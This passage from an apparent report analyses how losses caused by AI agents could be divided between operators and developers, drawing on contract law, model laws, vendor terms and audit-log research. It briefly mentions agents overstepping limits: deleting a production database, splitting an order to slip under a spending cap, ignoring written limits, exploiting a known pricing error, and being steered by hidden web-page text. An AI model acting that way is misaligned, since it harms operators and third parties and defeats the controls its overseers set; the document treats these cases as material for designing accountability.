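
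Fear of the courts can also make people too careful. *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, by Pelled, models courts that cannot tell exactly how careful someone was. In the model, when precautions do little to prevent accidents, this uncertainty makes people spend more on them than they are worth, and the problem gets worse if courts treat the accident itself as a sign of fault. An operator facing such courts might pay for reviews that prevent almost nothing, or stop using agents for work they do well. An agreement that states which precautions are enough would help here too.

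The argument from evidence is an argument for keeping records. Someone has to switch on the interaction log before the agent starts, because nobody can later recover an approval that wasn't recorded. Memory is a poor substitute. MJ Rathbun's operator could not say when "Don't stand down" had entered the agent's personality file, and Fischhoff's students could not reconstruct what they would have thought without knowing the outcome. But a company can keep perfect logs without deciding who will pay. Deciding that in advance gives it a reason to record particular facts. If Crane's share had depended on whether he knew what the PocketOS token could do, Railway would have had a reason to record what its website told him when he created the token.

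Assigning a risk in advance should also make it cheaper to insure. Awad and colleagues predict that manufacturers who cannot estimate their liability for automated cars will charge substantially more for them, which will slow their adoption. This applies only to some losses. An insurer can cover an operator's own files without anyone settling fault in advance, just as fire insurance pays for a damaged kitchen whether a person or a faulty appliance started the fire. But when other people claim for damage and a court might hold either the operator or the developer liable, both need cover. If their two insurers knew the odds were even, each would charge for half of the loss. Since neither knows the odds, each is likely to charge for more than half, and customers then pay for part of the same risk twice.

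### Accepting responsibility in advance

Besides these practical arguments, there is a moral one, that a person can become responsible for a machine's actions by agreeing to be. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. In their proposal for automated warfare, a person of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if only this promise connects them to the harm, and in return enjoys the prestige of the office. Sparrow thought it unfair to hold an officer responsible for a choice the machine made, and the officer's consent is supposed to remove that unfairness.

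The philosopher Maximilian Kiener disagrees in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022). Kiener argues that people can make themselves *answerable* for harm an AI system causes just by saying so, either before or after the harm, much as a patient can permit an operation by consenting to it. Kiener denies that people can accept liability to blame and punishment in the same way.

A person who agrees to an unknown risk can easily become a scapegoat. A patient's consent counts because the surgeon has explained what might go wrong, but nobody can explain everything an agent might do. The person may also be under strong pressure to agree. Koch and Wellbrock's one-page agent charter names a human owner, which is sensible if that person can change the agent's access or switch it off. If the owner is a junior employee who can do neither, the charter only settles in advance whom the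 company will blame.

Whether the scapegoat objection succeeds depends on what the person agreed to. People can promise to pay for losses they cannot foresee, as insurers do, though insurers charge for it and limit the amount. People can also promise to investigate and explain. But they can't make themselves blameworthy by promising. If a woman agrees to take the blame for her brother's driving and he hits a cyclist, she may owe the cyclist money, but she has not driven badly. The objection therefore defeats any agreement to accept blame or punishment for whatever happens, but not an agreement to pay, or to investigate and explain, provided the person knew the main risks and was free to refuse. A senior officer is more likely to have been free to refuse than a junior employee, which is a good reason for Champagne and Tonkens to insist on high standing, but high standing does not make it just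 to punish someone who did nothing wrong.

Few people volunteer to answer for a harm once they know the consequences, even if, as Kiener thinks, they can still make themselves answerable then. Grigorev volunteered when he took the blame for the database that Claude Code deleted, and his case is memorable partly because it is unusual. A promise made beforehand does not depend on anyone being that honest after something goes wrong.

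### Objections to an advance agreement

An operator cannot list unexpected actions in advance, just as it cannot write a complete instruction, so an agreement that only lists forbidden acts is inadequate. An agreement can instead classify actions by their effects and name someone who pays for anything it leaves out.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, suggests which effects to choose. The students' trust varied by task and seemed to fall when an action was irreversible and visible to outsiders. The study also identified *delegation regret*, in which users are unhappy that an agent went beyond what they meant to authorise, even though its output was correct. An agreement could require consent for every action that is irreversible or commits the operator to outsiders. The developer would pay if the agent skipped that step, unless the operator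 had switched it off, and the operator would pay for everything else. Such a rule would cover the Davos sponsorship and the PocketOS deletion even if nobody had foreseen them.

Part of the objection applies even to a well-made agreement. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. An operator may have accepted "everything else" on paper while the agent chooses which options the operator sees. If the loss is then far larger than either party imagined, the agreement may bankrupt someone who had little real control. A cap on what the operator owes would prevent that, but someone else would have to bear the losses above it.

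The stronger party also tends to write the terms and, like the clinic in Xiao's model, may choose the share that suits it. This objection applies only to terms that one side dictates, and a legislature can limit those or set the shares itself. Still, a great many agreements are dictated this way, because private users can rarely negotiate. Having no agreement doesn't protect them much either, since a user who loses files and cannot afford to sue bears the loss anyway.

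No contract, however fair, can take away the rights of someone who did not sign it. A contract between Air Canada and its chatbot's supplier could not have removed Jake Moffatt's claim against the airline, and Scott Shambaugh had no say in the terms under which an anonymous operator ran MJ Rathbun. The operator and the developer can agree only on which of them finally pays, after the victim has claimed from one or both. They also cannot bind an outsider who misled the agent, because the outsider signed nothing. Shapira and colleagues note that an initiative the American standards agency NIST announced in February 2026 prioritises agent identity and authorisation. Better standards could help an operator identify the outsider, but the claim against the outsider would still rest on general law.

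Finally, a fixed share may lead parties to take less care, as the prevention-cost example showed. This objection does not apply if the agreement ties payment to what each party did, but then someone has to judge their conduct after the loss, when hindsight can affect the verdict.

The best way to limit that effect is to name precautions that anyone can check. Kamin and Rachlinski's students had to estimate how likely the flood had been, and those who knew it had happened gave higher estimates. If the city had agreed in advance to keep an attendant on the bridge, the students would only have had to find out whether one was there. However, an operator may take the listed precautions and neglect the rest. After an accident, the parties can add the precaution they missed, but it should apply only to later tasks, because applying it to the accident itself would again mean judging an old decision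 by its outcome.

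## Rules and contracts that fix the division in advance

Parties who want to divide responsibility in advance can start from existing legal texts, such as the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a country enacts it. This one covers contracts that people make or carry out through automated systems, so it would apply to an agent that buys a printer but not to one that wipes its operator's database.

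### Attribution under the Model Law

Under Article 7, an order placed by an agent is attributed according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the order is attributed to the person who used the system to place it. That person cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

In the official guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the procedure can come from a framework contract between regular trading partners or from the rules of a platform that both have joined. Without a procedure, a court looks for the person with the strongest link to the act, who need not have known about the individual steps. The court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

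Attribution does not determine who finally pays. An operator may owe a seller the price of goods that its agent ordered by mistake, and still have a claim against the agent's developer. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law, so it helps divide the risk between an operator and the people its agent deals with, but not between the operator and the developer. Much like California's ban on blaming the machine, Article 10 of the Model Law says that a party that fails to comply with the law cannot excuse itself merely because it used an automated system.

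### When the other side cannot rely on the agent's act

Article 8 makes an exception for some surprises. It is optional, because many of those who worked on the text thought that existing contract law could handle the problem and that a special rule might interfere with it. The exception applies only if four conditions hold:

1. The parties have not agreed otherwise.
2. The agent's act counts as the act of one of the parties, here called the user.
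3. The user "could not reasonably have expected the action".
4. The other party knew that the user did not expect it, or should have known.

If all four hold, the other party cannot rely on the act. For example, it cannot claim that a contract exists or sue the user for breaking one.

The third condition depends on what the user could reasonably have expected, whatever the user actually thought. UNCITRAL mentions the type of transaction, the customs of the trade, past dealings between the parties and what the user had learned about the system. A user who failed to foresee an act therefore has no protection if a more careful user would have expected it.

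Suppose an office's agent mistakenly orders 1,000 chairs instead of 10 from a supplier that has sold the office about ten chairs a year for five years. The supplier cannot insist on payment, because it should have realised that the office could not reasonably have expected such an order. If the agent sends the same order to a supplier that knows nothing about the office, that supplier can probably hold the office to it.

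Under these rules, Heyneman would probably have had to honour the Davos sponsorship. Unless the agent had mentioned Heyneman's budget, the businessman in Switzerland had little reason to think the offer would surprise Heyneman, since companies pay such sums to sponsor conferences. The businessman could not see Heyneman's instructions to the agent, and Heyneman could have set a spending limit, though the result may seem hard on him.

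Article 8 still requires someone to decide after the event what each side should have expected, and hindsight could distort both answers. A judge who knows that the agent ordered 1,000 chairs may think that the office should have foreseen the order, which would hurt the office's case, and that the supplier should have spotted the mistake, which would help the office's case.

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law. In September, UNCITRAL's table of which countries have adopted its texts had no column for it (UNCITRAL, 2026), and UNCITRAL's report on its 2025 activities did not list it among the model laws that countries enacted that year (UNCITRAL, 2026). A country could still have borrowed some of the rules without reporting it. Some countries may enact the Model Law later, because the Commonwealth has drafted its own model law to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according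 to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Courts have decided what happens when two programs make a contract no sensible person would have made. The best-known case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also placed most of the standing offers on it, through a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, so it stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, other traders used up the remaining offers.

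Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on other people's offers. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price so that it could keep running when there were too few offers. The fallback was 10 bitcoin per ether, compared with a market price of about 0.04 bitcoin.

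In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Under Quoine's terms, once the exchange had filled an order and notified the customer, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel a trade based on an "aberrant value". The court held that this statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without alerting customers that the terms had changed. The statement would not have applied anyway, because it covered prices that the exchange's system had miscalculated, and both programs had worked as designed. The court also refused to read an unwritten right to cancel into the contract, because that would have contradicted the written term.

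Quoine also argued in its defence that the two customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court may set the contract aside, but only if that side behaved unconscionably. Neither rule is easy to apply when nobody on either side knew about the trades until they were over.

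The majority decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time of programming until the contract was made. It therefore asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and had meant to profit from that. It found that he had not. He thought such a trade unlikely and learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. If he had found out beforehand and let the program run to exploit the fault, the result could have been different. The majority also thought that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but had made no mistake about the price itself.

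One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test is closer to Article 8, under which it can be enough that the other party should have known. But Article 8 does not specify when the other party should have known, and B2C2's staff saw the trades only once they were complete. The parties can also agree to override the article, and a court might well treat the rule that filled orders were irreversible as such an agreement.

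Quoine's own term determined the result even though nobody at the company had imagined this chain of events, which shows how much an advance rule can settle. The result was reasonable because Quoine's oversight had started the trouble. The term might have worked less well if an outsider had caused the failure.

### Agents that do not follow a fixed program

The majority relied on B2C2's program being *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. If a program can do only what its programmer told it to, it makes sense to trace the price back to the programmer's reasons. An agent built on a language model has no comparable programmer, because the developer did not choose the price and the operator may have written only a sentence or two. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should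 count when such a system makes a contract without human involvement.

Suppose a shop lists €900 laptops at €9 by mistake. A firm's AI purchasing agent notes in its log that the price is probably an error, and orders forty. Nobody at the firm sees the note. If an employee had placed the order thinking the same thing, the firm could not have enforced the contract. If only the knowledge of people counts, the firm can keep the laptops because it used an AI agent instead of an employee. The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whose criticism of the trial judgment the court quotes, warned that a strict requirement of actual knowledge would exempt anyone who trades by algorithm from the rules on mistake.

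Part of the ruling applies easily to AI agents. The court also counted what "the person running the algorithm" knew before the contract was made, which would cover an operator who discovers that an agent is collecting other people's pricing errors and leaves it running. For the rest, courts could sensibly borrow from the law on employees. A company generally counts as knowing what its staff learn in the course of their work, and courts could treat what an agent recorded before placing an order as the company's knowledge too. However, this would give developers a reason to build agents that record less.

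UNCITRAL considered including a rule for determining the state of mind of a person who uses an AI system. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it to use. UNCITRAL eventually left the matter to judges because national laws differ so much in what they require a party to know or intend.

### Contract terms for businesses and rules for consumers

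Businesses can divide responsibility by contract without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts proposals for legal reform, is working with UNCITRAL on terms that businesses could copy into their contracts. The latest version, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), is a working draft dated 28 May 2026 that the ELI has not adopted.

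Like the Model Law, the draft starts from the rule that whoever uses a system is responsible for its acts. It then lets businesses choose among three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", which can lead to different answers about the same purchase. In the table, the buyer has set a €2,000 cap in its agent's settings, but the contract with the seller does not mention the cap.

| An outcome is unexpected if it | The agent pays €1,900 for a printer that costs €600 elsewhere | The agent pays €2,400 for a printer at the normal price |
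|---|---|---|
| Falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | No | No |
| Is one the parties could not reasonably expect | Probably | Probably not |
| Departs from the limits or aims the user set, as the contract allows | No, unless the user asked for the lowest price | Yes |

A definition based on the user's own settings is the easiest to apply, since anyone with access to the settings can check them. But the seller cannot see them, so the buyer can cancel for a reason the seller could not have known. If the contract itself contains the cap, both sides know about it, and the answer does not depend on what anyone considers reasonable. A reasonableness standard covers the overpriced printer, which the other definitions miss, but it lets the two sides dispute what each should have expected.

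The draft also offers several options for what follows an unexpected outcome. Under the mildest, the user may only object promptly and ask the other party to drop the deal. Under the others, the user does not have to honour the outcome, although it may have to give prompt notice. One version expressly allows the user to keep an unexpected deal that it likes.

That version favours the user. Suppose a buyer's agent unexpectedly orders 5,000 litres of heating oil in the morning. The buyer can wait until the afternoon, then keep the order if the price of oil has risen or reject it if the price has fallen. The seller bears the risk either way. Under Article 8, the buyer could reject the order only if the seller had reason to know that it was unexpected. Sellers who accept the draft's term will want a very short deadline for notice, or a higher price.

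The contract can also list the systems each side may use, a precaution that anyone can check. In one version, a party that uses an unlisted system is responsible for everything that system does, must compensate the other party for any losses, and loses the protection for unexpected outcomes. Each party can also promise that its system's settings match the limits in the contract. An operator that wrote "no more than €2,000" in the contract but never entered the cap in its agent's settings would then have broken that promise, whatever the agent did.

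Consumers can rarely negotiate such terms. For them, the ELI adopted its *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in 2025. Like the Model Law, these are models for legislation, but they cover the contract under which a company supplies the assistant as well as the purchases the assistant makes. Rules on the supply contract can deal with conflicts of interest, such as a provider's hidden deal with a seller. The business terms address only the buyer and the seller, or a platform and the businesses that trade on it.

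Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner expect that their terms would need changes before use with consumers. Under EU law, a consumer is not bound by an unfair term that a business wrote and the consumer had no chance to influence. A shop that made customers responsible for every purchase by their assistants, however unusual, might therefore be unable to enforce the term. A business buyer has less protection, so it has more reason to read the definitions before signing.

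### Signed payment mandates

A seller usually cannot see what a buyer has told its agent, which is a difficulty for both the Model Law and the ELI draft. A *payment mandate*, a digital document in which the buyer states what the agent may buy, can remove this difficulty. The buyer signs it with a cryptographic key, so anyone can detect a later change.

Google built its Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases by AI agents, around signed documents called mandates. In the version it published in September 2025, a buyer who is present to approve the purchase signs a *cart mandate*, which lists the exact goods and the price. A buyer who will be away signs an *intent mandate* beforehand, which describes the goods and sets conditions such as a maximum price. The agent may then complete any purchase that meets the conditions without asking again. The bank and the card network receive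 a separate *payment mandate*, which shows that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present. A standard this new can change quickly, so a contract that relies on it should name the version.

The protocol supplies evidence about a disputed payment, but the card network's rules, the contracts between the parties, and payments law determine who bears the loss. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, for example, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, although a customer who was grossly careless with their security details may have to bear the loss.

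A buyer who signed a cart mandate for a particular sofa will find it hard to deny authorising the payment, and has to rely on the seller's returns policy or any legal right to withdraw. If the agent pays €2,400 under an intent mandate with a maximum of €2,000, the buyer has a strong argument that the payment was unauthorised. If the bank refunds it, the card network's rules determine whether the bank or the seller bears the cost. If the agent meets every condition but buys an ugly sofa for €1,500, the buyer authorised the payment and has to seek compensation from the developer, if from anyone.

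A mandate also changes the seller's position under Article 8. A seller who has seen a limit of €2,000 should know that the buyer does not expect an order for €2,400, so the fourth condition is much easier to meet. But the seller also learns how much the buyer is prepared to pay. Buyers could avoid this by letting the bank check the limit instead, but then the seller would know no more than before.

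The signature proves that someone used the buyer's key, but the buyer may still not have understood the conditions, and the conditions may still be incomplete. An intent mandate for "a good office chair under €300" leaves the agent as much to decide as the office manager's request to cancel unused subscriptions.

### Dividing the losses of a purchasing agent

An operator and a developer can combine these tools in a short agreement. Suppose a small architecture firm uses an agent to buy equipment. The agent may spend up to €2,000 per order, and only with sellers on the firm's list. The developer's payment system can block any order that breaks either limit, if the firm has switched blocking on. The agreement divides any loss that remains after refunds, returns and resale. It does not affect the rights of sellers or others who have not signed it.

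| What happens | Remaining loss | Firm pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a scanner that is too small for the firm's drawings | €800 | €800 | €0 |
| A €2,600 order goes through although blocking is on | €600 | €0 | €600 |
| The same order goes through with blocking off and the limit only in the agent's instructions | €600 | €300 | €300 |
| An approved seller takes €1,500 and delivers nothing | €1,500 | €1,500 | €0 |
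| The agent splits a €3,600 order into two orders of €1,800 | €3,600 | €2,000 | €1,600 |

The agent stays within its limits but makes a poor purchase, a €1,800 scanner that the firm resells for €1,000. The firm bears the €800 loss because it chose to let the agent spend that much without asking, and it knows better than the developer what size its drawings are. If the developer paid for every disappointing purchase, it would be insuring customers against buying things they don't like, and they would have little reason to describe what they need. There should be two exceptions. If the firm had stated the size and the agent ignored it, the loss should be treated as a breach of a written limit. If the agent chose the scanner because the developer earned a commission on it, the developer should pay for the whole loss.

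*A breach of an enforced limit.* The firm switched blocking on, as the agreement required, and only the developer could have made it work. The table assumes the firm keeps the goods and can use them, so its loss is the €600 above the limit. If the firm has no use for the goods, the developer should pay whatever the firm cannot recover by returning or reselling them. The developer may have a claim against a payment company whose system failed. The seller keeps its €2,600 unless it knew about the limit, for instance from a mandate.

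In this breach of a limit stated only in words, both sides could have prevented the loss. The agent ignored a plain instruction, which is a fault in its execution, and the firm left off a control that would have taken a minute to switch on. An equal split gives both the firm and the developer a reason to do better, and it matches the Shapley value for one necessary factor on each side. If the firm had to pay the full €600 because it left the control off, the developer would have no financial reason to make its agents obey written limits, and many limits, such as "nothing that needs special installation", are hard to enforce in any other way. If the product offered no way to block the order, the developer should pay the full amount, because the firm had nothing to switch on.

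If an approved seller commits fraud, the seller owes the money, and the firm should first try to recover it from the seller or through its bank. If that fails, the firm bears the loss, because it put the seller on the list. If a stranger pretended to be an approved seller, the developer should pay when its system had the real seller's account details and failed to compare them with the stranger's. If the firm had listed its sellers by name alone, the system had nothing to compare, and the firm should pay. The developer should also pay if hidden text on a web page tricked the agent into buying something, since the firm cannot teach the agent to tell a seller's page from its own instructions.

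Nobody listed the following case. The firm asks for custom display panels that cost €3,600. The agent cannot place the order, so it places two orders for half the panels each. Both are within the limit and go to an approved seller, and the blocking works as the developer designed it. The firm had wanted the panels only if they cost less than €2,000, and it can neither return nor resell them.

Under the agreement, the firm pays for any unlisted loss up to €2,000 per task, and the developer pays the rest. The firm has already considered that figure, since it had accepted that a single order could cost it that much. For losses above that amount, the developer is better placed to find the pattern and correct it for every customer. The ceiling should not protect the firm if it switched off a control that would have prevented the loss, because otherwise it could be careless knowing that its share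 was capped. Once both know about split orders, they can add a weekly spending limit for later purchases.

The developer has a good reason to resist this rule. If 1,000 customers use the same agent and it starts splitting orders for all of them in the same week, the developer would owe €1.6 million on losses like this one. The developer will probably ask for a ceiling on its total payments, or charge every customer enough to pay for insurance. If both sides had ceilings, the agreement would not require anyone to pay for losses above them, so the firm would bear those losses unless it had insured against them.

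## What current terms assign and what the records can prove

Few people who use an AI agent have an agreement like the architecture firm's. Most have accepted the developer's standard terms, which put nearly all the loss on the user. Anyone who wants to dispute that allocation after an incident needs evidence of what the user allowed and what the agent did, and current products often don't keep it.

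### Terms that put the risk on the user

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared fourteen policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The tools' developers typically gave users the rights to the output and made users responsible for checking that it was correct and legal. This duty was the same whether an engineer accepted one suggested line or let an agent rewrite a program overnight. Similarly, all the generative AI terms of service that *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined made the user liable for outputs, and none made the provider liable.

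Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, archived more recent terms in August 2026, and the wording is blunt:

- Sourcegraph, which sells a coding assistant, tells customers: "You are solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use."
- Clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms makes the user responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions".
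- Cursor's clause 1.7 covers a feature that runs code without a person's confirmation. Anyone who switches it on accepts all the risks, including data loss, and is "SOLELY RESPONSIBLE FOR ANY IMPACT".

Cursor last updated these terms on 13 August, so they may differ from the ones in force when its agent deleted the PocketOS database in April. A customer who turned on automatic execution today and lost a database the same way would probably have agreed beforehand to bear the loss.

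Some terms also limit what a user can recover. Treude quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, which capped the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater. Under those terms, someone who had paid $60 and lost files worth $5,000 could claim at most $100, or 2 percent of the loss. In the earlier prevention-cost example, the developer had a financial reason to add a confirmation step only if it bore a far larger share of the loss. A developer may still add one to keep its customers, but it has little other reason to under terms like these.

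OpenAI promises some business customers that it will cover certain claims about the model's output, unless the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. This resembles the architecture firm's agreement, where payment depended on whether the firm had switched blocking on. Such a term is fairer than a flat cap, but it works only if someone can prove which features were on at the time.

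Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that users who accept a service should bear the risk of relying on it, because they could have refused it or arranged a backup. The provider remains responsible only for serious bugs. Burgess concedes that people often accept terms "with only half a thought". A bigger problem with the argument is that refusing one developer's terms achieves little when its competitors offer much the same ones.

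### Nine steps from task to deployment

Farrag and Saber wanted to know how the duty to check fits the way people work with coding agents. They archived 121 documents, including a few duplicates. Among them were the documentation for four tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's own controls, and eighteen policy documents from seven developers. They published the study in August 2026 and revised it heavily in September.

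They divided the work into nine events. Someone assigns a task, the agent's plan gets approval, the agent writes the change, and it opens a *pull request*, which is a proposal to add the change to the main code. Automated checks run, someone reviews the change, someone approves it, someone merges it into the main code, and finally it is deployed to the live system. For each event they asked about five things:

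- *authority*, or who may take the step
- *execution*, or who took it and under whose name
- *verification*, or who has to check it and whether the product enforces the check
- *consequence*, or whom the terms make responsible
- *record*, or what evidence remains

The terms in the eighteen policy documents do not cover any of the nine individual events. Five, including review and merging, do not appear at all, and words for the other four appear only in unrelated senses, such as the "assignment" of a contract to another company. A user who must validate output "before use" therefore cannot tell from the terms whether that means before merging or before deployment.

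The documentation gives more detail but often leaves the operator unsure how the product is set up. Farrag and Saber listed eighteen checks, of which fifteen block the work until a person or a system has performed them. The developers say that an operator can switch thirteen of those fifteen on or off, or that some people may bypass them. For nine of the fifteen, no developer states whether the check is on by default, so Farrag and Saber had to infer it. An operator who keeps the default settings may therefore not know which conditions it has set.

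### When the product does the checking

Clause 1.4 makes Cursor's users responsible for evaluating suggestions, but Cursor also sells a feature that can evaluate them instead. After the user has set approval criteria and a maximum level of risk once, the feature rates each pull request and can approve those within the limit. It withholds approval if another AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a human, and Cursor warns that it does not replace a full code review. The feature can still approve a low-risk change that no one has read. On 1 September, GitHub announced that its AI reviewer could also approve pull requests if an administrator allows it.

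The clause and the feature do not strictly contradict each other, and Farrag and Saber accept that users ordinarily keep the duty even when they delegate the checking. Their objection is about evidence, because the platform stores much the same approval whether a person studied the change or a program rated it. GitHub's audit log, which records who did what, has a field that marks an action as an agent's. But Cursor's approvals can run under a team's shared account, and Farrag and Saber found no page on whether GitHub would mark those approvals as an agent's.

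The distinction between conditions and execution suggests a fairer division than clause 1.4. The risk limit is a condition, so the user should answer for setting it too high. If the product rates the deletion of a customer database as low risk, the developer should bear at least part of the loss, because the rating is part of execution and the user relied on the product to make that judgment.

### What an approval proves

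Farrag and Saber found no record, for any of the nine events in any of the four tools, that would show that a user had carried out the duty to check. The records show only that someone took an action. GitHub's audit log, for example, records approvals and comments as the same kind of event, has no field for what the reviewer assessed, and keeps each entry for 180 days. The pull request page normally keeps a record of who approved the change, but it doesn't show what the approver examined either. An engineer can therefore approve a change without reading it, while one who reads it carefully and merges it without submitting a review leaves no evidence of having read it.

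It is hard to prove that a reviewer read a change, because reading leaves no record by itself and a compulsory tick box shows only that somebody ticked it. A company could keep better evidence by recording which tests the reviewer ran, what they asked and how long they had the change open. These records wouldn't prove good judgment, but they would help distinguish a serious review from an approval clicked after two seconds.

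Farrag and Saber's positive findings look fairly solid. A second person independently repeated 25 of the classifications and agreed on 23. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 on whether a check was compulsory and 0.75 on whether a person performed it, though each figure is based on about a dozen decisions. Both disagreements concerned GitHub's rule that its agent cannot approve or merge its own work. The second person could not find the rule in the archive because the page had failed to download.

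Farrag and Saber's negative findings deserve more caution. They made eight claims that the documentation did not address some point, and later readers refuted five of them. For instance, they reported that Claude Code's documentation described no barrier to merging, but another reader found a page explaining that one mode blocks the merge of a pull request that no human has approved. Their claim that no record shows the user's checking is also a negative finding. Two further readings supported it, but it was not formally retested as the other eight were, and Farrag and Saber advise weighing it against the fact that five of those eight were refuted.

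They also studied what developers publish, which may differ from what happens in practice, and they know of no dispute whose outcome depended on a missing record. They cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand and found that only 15.4 percent of the merged ones showed explicit involvement by a reviewer. Some of the others may have had a careful reader who left no trace, so the lack of a record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed them.

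### What a log needs, and who should keep it

To separate conditions from execution, a log has to record what the operator had set when the agent acted and what the agent then did. Treude recommends recording prompts, tool calls and the model version, so that an investigator can trace finished code back through the agent's actions. The incidents described earlier suggest that logs should include slightly more than this.

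| What to record | What it would help settle |
|---|---|
| Instructions, and who gave them | Whether Heyneman had ruled out paying for a slot in Davos, or whether Ash was obeying its owner or a stranger |
| Permissions in force, and who granted them | What Kiro's role allowed, and what the PocketOS token could do |
| Approvals and refusals, with what the approver saw | Whether a person agreed to this step or to something milder |
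| Actions and their results, with times | What the agent did, whatever its own summary claims |
| Versions of the model, the product and any instruction files | Whether MJ Rathbun or its operator added "Don't stand down" |

The log has to record the permissions in force at the time of the action, because a sensible operator tightens them straight after an accident. Without that entry, nobody can reliably answer Yao's question about whether a step fell within the permissions granted.

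Several companies hold parts of the record. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the developer is likely to know which model ran, the hosting company which command arrived, and the operator what it had asked for. But GitHub keeps one class of audit-log events for only seven days, and a user can stop Claude Code from recording the model's name in the code changes it makes. The party that a record would embarrass may also hold the only copy, so the safest arrangement is for the operator and the developer each to receive a copy as the agent works, with a digital fingerprint that reveals later edits.

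If a record is missing, whoever controlled it should have to prove the fact it would have shown. A developer that cannot produce the approvals for an irreversible step should have to prove by other means that the agent asked. An operator that switched off logging should have to prove that its permissions were as narrow as it claims. This gives both a reason to keep records and counteracts the incentive to build agents that record less.

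The rule should settle only the fact that the missing record would have shown, since losing an approval record does not make a developer responsible for an operator's missing backups. It should not penalise a private user for failing to keep a log that the product never offered. It should also stop applying after an agreed period, because logs can contain passwords and customers' data, and keeping them forever is risky.

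### How well AI can find the faulty step

Even a complete log may run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the decisive mistake. They usually start with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts had marked which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 percent.

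Results have improved a great deal since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how information passes from one step to the next. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, and a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the table with another list. The comparison was the faulty step, but the error became visible in the final answer, which gave five shared films instead of six. With the best of three underlying models, the method found the right agent in 72.3 percent of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7 percent.

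Recent models also do better when simply shown the log and asked which step caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several OpenAI and Anthropic models this way and found that the log's length greatly affected how often they identified the step.

| Method | Failures | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
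| Best automated method in 2025 | Who&When | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Who&When, short logs (9 steps on average) | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | Who&When, long logs (29 steps on average) | 39.3% |
| DeFA | Who&When, all logs | 52.7% |
| RecordRoute | Errors that researchers had planted | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute | Two sets of natural failures | 27.1% and 37.5% |

The 90.9 percent comes from Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, who trained a small program on failures with known causes. The same method was less accurate on mistakes that agents made by themselves. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) offers a likely explanation. In two of the agent systems behind the planted errors, a simple program that scored each step without comparing it with any other found 95 to 100 percent of the faulty steps. In one of these systems, the agent's written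 reasoning nearly always stopped after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time. A program can learn such clues without learning to find mistakes. When Duan and colleagues tested their program on agent systems it had not trained on, it was right 49.0 percent of the time overall, about as often as always choosing the last step.

Real incidents have the advantage that somebody has usually complained. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint and works backwards to the faulty step. Where the log contains no complaint, the method uses a substitute written from what is known about the failure. On the two parts of Who&When, it found the faulty step 37 and 14 percent more often than the strongest earlier method tested.

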